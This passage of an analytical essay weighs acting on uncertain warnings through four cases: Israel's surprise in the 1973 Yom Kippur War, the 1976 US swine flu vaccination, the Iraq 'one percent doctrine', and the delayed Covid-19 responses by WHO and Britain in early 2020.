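Some of this confidence came from Israel's six-day victory over Egypt, Jordan and Syria in June 1967. According to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Israeli intelligence had known the Egyptian army's plans and weaknesses, and even the hours at which its air defences were exposed. The Israelis came to expect that in the next war their intelligence would be as good and their opponents would perform as poorly.

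### How "the Concept" decided which signs would count

Israeli intelligence judged the risk of war by a set of assumptions known as *the Concept*. Analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's airfields and missiles that could deter Israeli raids deep inside Egypt, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Copple describes the Concept as an informal checklist of steps that together would amount to a warning.

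The Concept made sense for a full-scale war to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. But in October 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, ordered his army to prepare a much smaller operation, in which it would cross the Suez Canal and take a strip about 10 kilometres deep, within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles on the other bank. Sadat hoped that this would force negotiations over the rest of the Sinai. He did not need long-range bombers for this plan, so Egypt's lack of them no longer showed that Israel was safe, but Israeli intelligence continued to treat it as reassuring.

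The analysts still had to explain why so many Egyptian troops were at the canal. Egypt had held invasion exercises there every year since the late 1960s, and the Israelis were used to the yearly surge of troops. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for another exercise, and it later announced that it had released 20,000 of them. The Syrian build-up also had an innocent explanation. Israel had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so Syria might have feared an Israeli attack.

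The Egyptian forces were much larger than in earlier years. Shortly before the attack, Israeli analysts counted 1,350 tanks, 2,000 artillery pieces and an estimated 100,000 troops in photographs of their lines. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, Israel had 90 tanks near the canal and another 200 a few hours away. "You can get a stroke just from the numbers," said the defence minister, Moshe Dayan. King Hussein of Jordan had also warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, ten days before the war. Yet on 5 October military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low".

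The leaders of military intelligence didn't tell the government how much their own analysts disagreed. By then, five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. No other body assessed intelligence reports for the government, so ministers had no competing estimate. Although the army needed a clear warning from Zeira, he also held back from using further ways of collecting information, which the Agranat Commission thought might have revealed important facts.

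### The morning of 6 October 1973

The clearest warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Sadat who was spying for Israel. The night before the war, he met in London with Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reports that Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. Meir received the warning at 3:50 a.m.

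At 8:05 she met her advisers to decide how many reservists to call up and whether to strike first. The Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) translates parts of the minutes. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to call up 200,000 reservists at once. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, with more to follow that night if things got worse. He feared that if Israel called up everyone before any shots were fired, other countries would say it had started the war. Elazar expected them to say so however many were called up, and he preferred that Israel be blamed and win the war.

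Zeira still doubted that war would come. He agreed that the Egyptians and Syrians were ready to attack at any moment, but thought Sadat knew he would lose and had no need to go to war. Meir sided with Elazar on the call-up because she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position if war came. According to Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Dayan had accepted a full mobilisation by the end of the meeting.

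Elazar also wanted to attack the Syrian air force before it could take off, which he said would save many lives. Meir was tempted but decided against it, as Dayan advised. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised Israel never to give others grounds to accuse it of starting a war.

Marwan's warning was enough to justify mobilisation, which Israel could order without anyone else's consent. But a first strike, like Kennedy's confrontation over Cuba, would have had to look justified abroad. A spy's report could hardly have achieved that, especially since Israel could not reveal who he was. Meir therefore had a diplomatic reason not to strike first, and she may have been right. The United States later sent large quantities of arms, though historians disagree about how much they affected the fighting.

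The mobilisation began at about 9 a.m., and the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the attack started shortly before 2 p.m. The Israelis had expected it at 6 p.m. They had received about ten hours' warning instead of 48. In the Sinai only three of the 300 available tanks were in position, so the Egyptians crossed the canal almost unopposed. About 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first 30 hours. Israel recovered and was winning by the time of the ceasefire, but it lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war.

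### Precautions that did not need proof

Stalin rejected the evidence he had, whereas Israel's defence relied on evidence that Egypt could withhold. The contrast isn't perfect, because Zeira held to the Concept nearly as stubbornly as Stalin held to his view of Hitler. But Meir acted within hours of receiving strong evidence, which came too late because the army's plan required at least two days' notice.

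Israel could have fixed that plan without changing Zeira's mind. The army could have prepared to hold both fronts with regular troops alone and moved its tanks forward sooner. It did take one such precaution in early October, sending an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front, and raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Intelligence still thought war unlikely, but Syria had the forces to attack, and the Golan lay close to Israeli towns.

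Gat credits these tanks with saving the Golan, together with a reserve brigade whose camp the army had moved forward during an alert earlier that year. The alert was a false alarm, but the move proved useful when war came a few months later.

Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. In INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019), Shmuel Even credits Elazar for managing the risk this way, but finds that he and Dayan misjudged how hard it would be for the regular troops to hold out until the reserves arrived. In terms of the threshold rule, they underestimated the loss that mobilisation could prevent, and so set the action threshold too high.

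The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Barnea applies similar reasoning to the early hours of 7 October 2023, when Israeli officers judged a Hamas attack unlikely and did not issue a warning. He argues that they should have given more weight to the consequences of being wrong. Even if the chance of an attack was small, an alert at dawn would have taken little effort.

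Stalin too could have taken precautions with few drawbacks, such as dispersing and camouflaging his aircraft, stopping the German reconnaissance flights and holding more of his troops further back. Interfering with the flights might have looked hostile, but hiding aircraft or moving them away from the border would hardly have threatened Germany. He could have done all this without believing that an invasion was likely, but he would have had to admit that he might be wrong about Hitler, and he had made it risky for anyone to suggest that.

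### Warnings of attacks that never came

The people who missed these warnings are easy to judge too harshly. Zeira later asked which of two parrots you would believe: a red one that predicts war every day, or a blue one that says every day that there will be no war and is right thousands of times in a row. The blue parrot has the better record, but it is useless for deciding what to do about the one day it is wrong. On the morning of the attack, Meir reminded Zeira of earlier talk of war, including specific dates, and asked whether this time was different.

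Heeding every warning would have been expensive. Israel had just over three million inhabitants, so calling up 200,000 reservists took about 6% of the population away from their homes and jobs. If Israel had done this for every Egyptian exercise since the late 1960s, it would have mobilized year after year for attacks that did not come, and the government might well have stopped mobilizing before 1973.

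Gat lists 13 surprise attacks that opened wars in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He claims that these were all the attempts anyone made, and that every one achieved surprise. He argues that historians know the century's wars too well to have overlooked any failed attempts. He accepts that an attacker can postpone an attack when the other side looks prepared, but still finds an unbroken run of successes remarkable.

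The second point seems more damaging than he allows. If a country mobilises in time and its enemy calls off the attack, there is no war to add to the list, and the mobilisation would probably look like a false alarm. Like Copple's examples, the list also leaves out threats that were never carried out, and Gat says that many build-ups are only threats.

Researchers have mostly studied the wars that did come. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, noted that many scholars had concentrated on events such as Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, still found the field focused on isolated failures. She objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures because this leaves out those that reduced the harm without preventing it. The extra tanks on the Golan are an example. Barnea also cites a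 warning that worked. A year before the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, the Mossad told Israeli ministers that his fall was likely, and Israel stockpiled oil before it happened.

Without a count of false alarms, a few successes are not enough to judge with much confidence whether Israel should have mobilised fully at the start of October 1973, when the troops at the canal might still have been there for an exercise. It is much harder to defend having no plan for a surprise attack, or leaving nearly 300 tanks out of position after Marwan's warning. Israel would have lost little by correcting those faults, even if the Egyptians had gone home.

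## The American swine flu vaccination of 1976: acting early on a threat that did not come

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population against a strain of influenza that had killed one soldier. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to have a rare and sometimes fatal side effect. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is based on official files and interviews with most of the people involved.

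### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill. Most had the Victoria strain, that year's ordinary flu. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four recruits, including one who had died after a night march. Investigators confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. It had evidently spread from person to person, which nobody had recorded on that scale since the 1920s.

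Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which by the estimates of the time killed 20 million people, 500,000 of them American. Hardly anyone under 50 would have resistance to the swine flu virus. The last two major changes in the flu virus, in 1957 and 1968, had each led to a pandemic, and many specialists expected another within a few years.

There was also evidence that the outbreak was a fluke in a crowded camp. By early March, investigators had found no spread among people elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps or abroad. Even at Fort Dix, the Victoria strain had displaced the new virus. Swine flu had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, and antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918.

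### How a small probability became a prediction

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met on 10 March. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who also attended, thought one was very likely. The advisers did not compare their figures, which they regarded as personal judgments rather than science. Few expected the disease to be as severe as in 1918.

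Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable a pandemic was and was told the probability was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero, and thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was expected to return and kill one million Americans.

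No new evidence had appeared in those five days. If an adviser had given a pandemic a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being as bad as 1918 if it did, the implied risk of Mathews's disaster would have been 1 in 2,500. Even with 20% for each, it would have been only 4%.

Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody spoke. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real. Several thought Ford had already decided and was using them as a backdrop. Ford learned from the vote that the experts supported the programme, but not how likely they thought a pandemic was. He announced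 the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

### Making the vaccine and giving it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs, and they needed a decision within about two weeks to make enough for the next flu season. That deadline applied only to production, since injections could not start before the summer. In his memo, Sencer nevertheless presented production and mass vaccination as a single choice, "go or no go".

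Russell Alexander, a professor of public health and one of the CDC's advisers, wanted to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. At the meeting on 10 March he asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the first samples to the CDC, made a similar case on national television. Sabin agreed with them by June. He wanted to train volunteers throughout the country who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two if the virus reappeared.

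The CDC had serious reasons to refuse. Its staff expected a pandemic strain to spread widely in less than two months, but vaccinating the country would take two or three, and people need about two weeks after an injection to develop immunity. State officials said their plans would lose momentum if they stopped. Officials also feared blame, and one of Sencer's colleagues had warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

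The results that autumn partly support the CDC's worry about speed. In a good week in mid-November, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have taken about 31 weeks to vaccinate 200 million. Some state officials claimed that they could have finished within two months in a real emergency, which is possible but untested. However, the CDC had compared stockpiling the vaccine with a programme that started on time, and the actual programme started late. The deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic began in August, and in August 1976 the vaccine was still in vats because the manufacturers could not get insurance.

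Other countries did less. Britain set up a small stockpile and a programme for high-risk groups, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have kept his full programme but started it only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

### The missing review points

The evidence about swine flu grew more reassuring all summer. By late June there had been no outbreak even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak. Trials had by then shown that a single dose of the vaccine either failed to protect children or made many of them feverish or sore.

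In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether their assumptions about the disease had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week, but nobody had ever given Ford an estimate of the probability. Ford pressed Congress to have the government take on the legal claims. Congress did so in August, after an outbreak of what became known as Legionnaires' disease had briefly looked like swine flu.

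The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later recommended scheduling formal re-evaluations of such a programme in advance. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should also state at the outset what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Alexander had come close to this in April, when he wrote to Sencer proposing to hold back if there were no significant outbreaks by September. That would have allowed a review after most of the southern hemisphere's flu season and before the first injections on 1 October.

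### The side effect and the halt

On 11 October, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after being vaccinated at a clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, though tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. So many old people were being vaccinated that some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence. CDC staff had expected such deaths, but the agency had not prepared the public for them, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

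The vaccine had a real side effect, Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. A Minnesota doctor reported a case in November, and by 14 December the CDC knew of 54 in ten states. Thirty of these patients had been vaccinated in the month before they fell ill. Officials could not describe the risk on a consent form until they had measured it, so on 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the programme. It had vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign had in a single season. Only one case of swine flu that autumn, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs.

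In January the CDC's advisers reviewed data suggesting that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times as likely. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that comes to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

The halt also stopped vaccination against Victoria flu, because manufacturers had mixed the civilian supply of that vaccine with the swine flu vaccine. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home early in 1977, Califano had to release both vaccines to protect high-risk people. Keeping some of the Victoria vaccine separate would have avoided this.

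Califano replaced Sencer, and the news broke in February 1977 during a televised meeting about the vaccine. Goldfield also lost his post that year. Neustadt and Fineberg give no reason, but report that colleagues never forgave him for going public. The CDC lost much of its standing with journalists and politicians, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected its next warning to sound like another false alarm. They thought the effect on the wider public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information. Gerwin's (2012) *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* found that, despite careful attention to the lessons of 1976, the government's messages in the 2009 swine flu pandemic still did not match what people believed about the vaccine's safety.

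### Whether Ford was wrong or unlucky

Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) point out in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that officials early in an epidemic have to weigh a small but almost certain harm from acting against a much larger harm that may never come. A rough calculation suggests that Ford's decision was reasonable if the only alternative was to do nothing. The pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. In a similar pandemic, vaccinating half the population with a vaccine that was 70% effective, the middle of the range experts gave, would prevent about 21,000 deaths. At the rate estimated later, the side effect would cause about 50 deaths whether or not the pandemic came. Counting only deaths, the action threshold is about 0.24%, or 1 in 400, far below the advisers' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic. The calculation leaves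 out paralysis, money and trust. It also uses a side effect rate that nobody knew in March.

But Ford could also have stockpiled the vaccine and waited. This would have saved little money, because the vaccine accounted for $100 million of Sencer's $134 million budget, but it would have exposed nobody to the side effect. By October, after a Southern Hemisphere winter without an outbreak, the chance of a pandemic may well have fallen below 1 in 400. Ford therefore seems to have been right, given what people knew at the time, to have the vaccine made, but wrong to commit in March to giving it to everyone.

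The side effect was partly bad luck. The first trials had about 3,000 volunteers, far too few to reveal a risk of 1 in 105,000. Still, the head of the CDC's surveillance team had expected some neurological complications and considered Guillain-Barré a likely one, but nobody planned how to respond.

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that under their approach some people would have to die of a new flu before mass vaccination began. That is hard to ask of a health official. But a pandemic does most of its harm after the first outbreaks, so good evidence can come in time to protect many people if vaccination is quick.

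### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. According to DeWees (2018), in *The Psychology of Perceiving Uncertainty*, President George W. Bush had been certain of the weapons because he assumed that Iraq would have cooperated with inspectors if it had none. When Bush questioned how strong the evidence was, CIA director George Tenet called it a "slam dunk". DeWees notes another explanation for Saddam's failure to cooperate, which is that he was trying to deter Iran.

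Official inquiries found the evidence much weaker than this. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the agencies' 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, found in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before peaceful options were exhausted.

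In a 2006 book, the journalist Ron Suskind linked the war to what he called the *one percent doctrine*, which was also the book's title. By his account, Vice President Dick Cheney heard in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, and said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Cheney had attended a meeting on the swine flu programme in March 1976 as Ford's chief of staff, but nothing suggests that he got the idea there.

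A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism justifies a great deal of intelligence work. But treating 1% as certainty overstates the average benefit of a measure a hundredfold, while its drawbacks stay the same. The doctrine also leaves out the chance that the response will create new dangers. The doctrine does not fully explain the invasion of Iraq, since Bush and Tenet thought it nearly certain that the weapons existed.

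In 1976 officials could discard unused vaccine and lose only the money. They could not take back an injection, but they could stop giving more, and Ford stopped the vaccinations on the day his advisers recommended it. By contrast, once the invasion of Iraq had overthrown the government, withdrawing the troops would not have restored it or the lives lost. Weak evidence can justify a measure that officials can stop, if they watch for new evidence and can accept the harm done before they stop it, but a measure they cannot undo usually needs stronger evidence.

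UN inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the invasion. Letting them continue would have required keeping an army waiting in the Gulf, which was expensive, and Saddam might have cooperated less as the threat of force faded. But further inspections would have produced more evidence, and the United States could still have invaded later.

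## January 2020: waiting for confirmation that the coronavirus spread between people

In 1976, investigators at Fort Dix showed that a new virus was spreading between people, but it then died out. In January 2020, officials were still waiting for proof that a new coronavirus spread between people while it was already spreading through the Chinese city of Wuhan. By April 2021, the disease it caused, Covid-19, had killed more than three million people.

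Whether the coronavirus spread between people determined what would stop it. Closing a market may be enough if people catch a virus only from the animals sold there, but if they catch it from one another, every country it reaches has to find and isolate the infected.

The fullest account of these weeks is *COVID-19*, the final report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel's review, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) requested in May 2020.

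### Five weeks of reports

For most of January, doctors and officials in China knew or suspected more than anyone said in public.

| Date | Known | Suspected | Said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, many linked to a seafood market | A new virus like SARS; spread within a family | Wuhan's health authority announced the cases and said it had found no obvious spread between people |
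| 3–5 January | 44 cases; a Wuhan laboratory had almost the whole genome of a new virus | Spread within families | WHO alerted all governments and reported no evidence of significant spread between people |
| 11–14 January | The genome, now public; a first case outside China, in Thailand | Limited spread between people | WHO said there was no clear evidence of spread between people |
| 20–21 January | Spread between people, including to health workers | Much wider spread than the case count showed | Chinese experts confirmed the spread on national television |
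| 22–23 January | 830 cases and 25 deaths in China; Wuhan in lockdown | Further spread abroad | WHO's emergency committee split, and WHO declared no emergency |
| 30 January | 98 cases in 18 other countries; spread between people in at least four of them | Many undetected cases | WHO declared an emergency but recommended no travel restrictions |
| 4 February | 20,471 cases and 425 deaths in China; 176 cases in 24 other countries | Undetected spread in some of those countries | WHO's director-general gave governments these figures |

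Taiwan and WHO later disputed whether Taiwan's email to WHO on 31 December had warned of spread between people. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen news of the outbreak and emailed to ask for more information, mentioning that doctors had isolated the patients. Taiwanese officials argued that any specialist would have understood this as a hint of spread between people. WHO replied that Taiwan had never mentioned such spread in the email. The warning was ambiguous, since doctors may isolate patients with an unexplained pneumonia as a precaution. WHO also learned of the outbreak that day from an online service that circulates reports of new diseases and from its own office in China.

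Doctors in Wuhan had stronger evidence. One woman who fell ill had been to the seafood market. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans looked similar to hers. The panel concluded that at the end of December there were already signs that the virus was probably spreading between people, but no definitive evidence. Later studies linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

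### What "no clear evidence" meant

On 14 January WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. The same day Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's technical work on the outbreak, told reporters there might have been limited spread, mainly within families. WHO had also recommended precautions for health workers. But someone who saw only the tweet could easily conclude that the virus did not spread between people, especially after others repeated it without the words "preliminary" and "clear".

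Failing to find proof of a danger is reassuring only if the search would probably have found proof if the danger were real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a virus spreads between people. Suppose also that, if it does, investigators had a 95% chance of finding clear proof by now. Their failure to find it should then lower his estimate to about 5%. If they had only a 30% chance, his estimate should still be about 41%.

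In mid-January the chance of finding clear proof was probably much closer to the second figure. Investigators have to find a cluster of cases and then show that its members did not all catch the virus from the same source. A husband and wife may have visited the same market or handled the same food. A nurse who falls ill after treating a patient is much better evidence, but her symptoms take time to appear.

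Covid-19 symptoms usually began about five days after infection but could take two weeks to appear. Someone infected on 1 January might fall ill on the 6th and infect a relative that day, who would fall ill on the 11th and go to hospital on the 18th. Chinese scientists had a test for the virus by 10 January. Until they had it, doctors could not easily tell these cases from other pneumonias. If infections doubled every week, more than five times as many people would have been infected by the 18th as by the 1st.

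Officials could infer the size of the outbreak from cases abroad before they had proof that the virus spread between people. By 17 January, Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan. Very few people in and around the city fly abroad in a given week, so three cases abroad implied many more at home. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 1,700 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January, when the official count was 41. The estimate was rough, with a range from about 400 to 4,500, and it did not prove spread between people, but even 400 cases would have been hard to explain by exposure at one market.

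### The emergency declaration and the lost month

A *public health emergency of international concern* is WHO's highest level of alert. The director-general declares one after consulting a committee of experts, and the affected country may present its views to that committee. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules for reporting outbreaks, an event is a potential emergency if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, or it carries a significant risk of leading to travel or trade restrictions.

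The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January, eight days before WHO made one. None of the four criteria requires proof that a disease spreads between people. The virus was new, and therefore unusual, and two other countries had found cases by 16 January. Chinese experts had in any case confirmed spread between people two days before the committee met. In its *Second report on progress* (2021), the panel said it was unclear why the committee had not met sooner and why it could not agree.

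Those eight days may have mattered less than they seem to, because most governments did little even after the declaration came on 30 January. The committee said then that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, and traced their contacts. The panel gave particular weight to the figures WHO presented on 4 February. The progress report puts confirmed cases in China at over 12,000 and the final report puts them at 20,471, while both give 176 cases elsewhere. The panel called these figures definitive evidence of spread between people and a clear signal to any country with even a handful of cases.

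Most countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Such testing could hardly detect local spread, so finding none was only weak evidence that there was none. A minister could still have found the figures reassuring, since more than 99% of known cases were in China.

The panel called February 2020 a "lost month". It thought most governments had failed to appreciate the threat and did not know how to respond. They were also unsure how serious the consequences would be, so waiting seemed less costly than acting. Governments could now wait for proof of how much harm the virus would do, as they could earlier for proof that it spread between people.

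### Assuming spread until shown otherwise

WHO had followed its usual practice of basing its advice to governments on the balance of existing evidence. The panel proposed that, for new respiratory pathogens of this kind, health authorities should instead assume sustained spread between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

The panel's rule moves the burden of proof, because officials would have planned for spread between people on the same inconclusive evidence that led WHO to treat it as only a possibility. Governments could have had advice to plan for it in the first days of January, about two weeks before Chinese experts confirmed the spread.

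The rule would also produce false alarms. WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, or about one every two days, but it declared only six emergencies between 2007 and the start of 2021. A rule that treated every event as a possible pandemic would be unworkable. New respiratory pathogens are much rarer, but some spread poorly. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which doctors first identified in 2012, has passed between people mainly in hospitals and households. Officials who assumed that MERS would keep spreading in the community would have been wrong.

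A rough calculation suggests how many such mistakes might be acceptable. The panel cites a forecast that Covid-19 would reduce the world's output by $22 trillion between 2020 and 2025. Suppose that assuming spread costs $10 billion each time, and that an earlier response to a pandemic of this size prevents 1% of the loss, or $220 billion. By the threshold rule, the assumption is worth making if more than about 4.5% of these alarms, or one in 22, are real. Only a handful of new respiratory viruses have caused alarm since SARS in 2003, and one of them became Covid-19. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it does not suggest that real alarms are as rare as one in 22.

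The $10 billion is a guess, and the actual cost would depend on which measures followed from the assumption. South Korea's MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 185 people and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion for the response. If every country closed its borders whenever a new virus appeared, the cost would be many times larger. Assuming that a virus spreads between people also doesn't mean assuming it will cause a pandemic. The virus at Fort Dix did spread between people, but no pandemic followed. The assumption of spread seems enough to justify protecting hospital staff, isolating patients, tracing their contacts and developing tests, but not closing schools.

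The calculation also leaves out how governments would respond to the rule. If reporting an unexplained pneumonia leads other countries to ban flights, the next government to find one has a reason not to report it. The International Health Regulations restrict unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but many countries imposed travel bans in 2020 anyway. Officials would also need to know when they could drop the assumption. They could do so, for example, after following the first patients' close contacts for four weeks, twice the longest usual incubation period, and finding none infected.

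### Taiwan and the United Kingdom

Taiwan came close to following this rule. On 31 December, the day it emailed WHO, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. In mid-January it sent two experts to the city, and on 15 January it required doctors to report suspected cases. It found its first case on 21 January. The first measures were cheap and easy to stop, and Taiwan looked for better evidence while using them. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths in a population of about 24 million. Most of its later deaths came in 2022, when vaccines were available.

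British officials noticed the outbreak almost as early. England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, wrote on 3 January that he was tracking it, according to a BBC article republished by the Saudi Gazette. Minutes from NERVTAG (2020), the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, show that it met to discuss the Wuhan outbreak on 13 January, the day Thailand confirmed its case. SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group for emergencies, first met on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

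Some scientists were already alarmed. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he became very concerned around 8 January, after reading a report from Wuhan, and that on 21 January he emailed Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity (*Module 2 Day 10 Transcript*, 2023).

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on the government's decisions in November 2025. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". Like the panel, Hallett called February 2020 a lost month in the *Module 2 Report*. ASIS International quotes a passage from the report that helps to explain why. Ministers and officials had clear advice that the virus would affect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, but they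 did not appreciate that this case was becoming more likely. Ford had a similar problem in 1976, when his advisers told him what swine flu might do but never how likely that was.

The inquiry's best-known finding is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier. That is 48% of the deaths in the first wave (Tanner, 2025, *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*). An effect this large is plausible for a fast epidemic. Deaths in a wave depend roughly on how many people are infected when growth stops, so the estimate implies that infections almost doubled in that week.

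The number is a model's estimate, and it assumes that people would have responded to a lockdown order on 16 March much as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious. The government had already advised people on 16 March to keep their distance and to isolate if anyone at home had symptoms. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from the timing of deaths that infections were falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, voluntary changes in behaviour caused much of the fall, and earlier advice might have saved many of the same lives as an earlier lockdown. The inquiry accepts that earlier restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, but it rejects the view that the lockdown was wrong by the time it came.

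The estimate also stops at 1 July. Some of the people an earlier lockdown protected could have caught the virus in the second wave, before they could get a vaccine. The figure does not count any harm from an extra week of lockdown either. It is good evidence that a week's delay did a lot of harm in March, but it can't be used to estimate the harm from the delay in January, when there were few infections in Britain to prevent.

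The contrast with Taiwan also cannot show exactly how much acting quickly helped. Both are islands, but Taiwan had been preparing since its experience with SARS. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early did much better. However, it chose the countries partly for their good or bad results, and those that acted early also tended to have clear lines of authority and governments that listened to scientific advice.

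### How much of the delay came from waiting for proof

Confirmation that the coronavirus spread between people came 20 days after the first public notice of the outbreak. Britain did not advise everyone to keep their distance until 56 days after that.

Concealment accounted for some of the first 20 days of delay. In early January the Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the whole genome on 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, China's health minister told provincial officials on 14 January that clusters of cases suggested the virus might spread between people. The public heard of this spread six days later. Governments elsewhere were therefore waiting partly for evidence that already existed. The panel made a milder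 criticism, finding that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

WHO could do little to speed this up. It asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on the 3rd, but its first mission did not reach Wuhan until the 20th. It had no power to send investigators without China's agreement. The panel concluded that the International Health Regulations, which member states had written, "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". But WHO did not need an inspection to tell governments to assume the virus was spreading between people. With a lower standard of evidence, it could have given that warning earlier despite the concealment.

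Concealment and WHO's weak powers can explain little of Britain's delay after 20 January. The inquiry found that ministers failed to see how far the virus had spread because there was too little testing and surveillance. The health department had also given misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared. *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was too optimistic and that the government had other priorities.

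Other countries' confidence in their preparations was also a poor guide to how well they would do. The United States ranked first in an academic index of readiness for epidemics, but neither that index nor the official assessments predicted which countries would do well. Supplies were short almost everywhere. In early February WHO warned of delays of four to six months for face masks and protective suits. Public use of masks soon led to a separate argument about evidence.

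For Britain, waiting for proof of spread therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the 76 days. An earlier warning would still have given the government two more weeks to order equipment and expand testing, but it might have wasted them, given how poorly it used the eight weeks after the confirmation.

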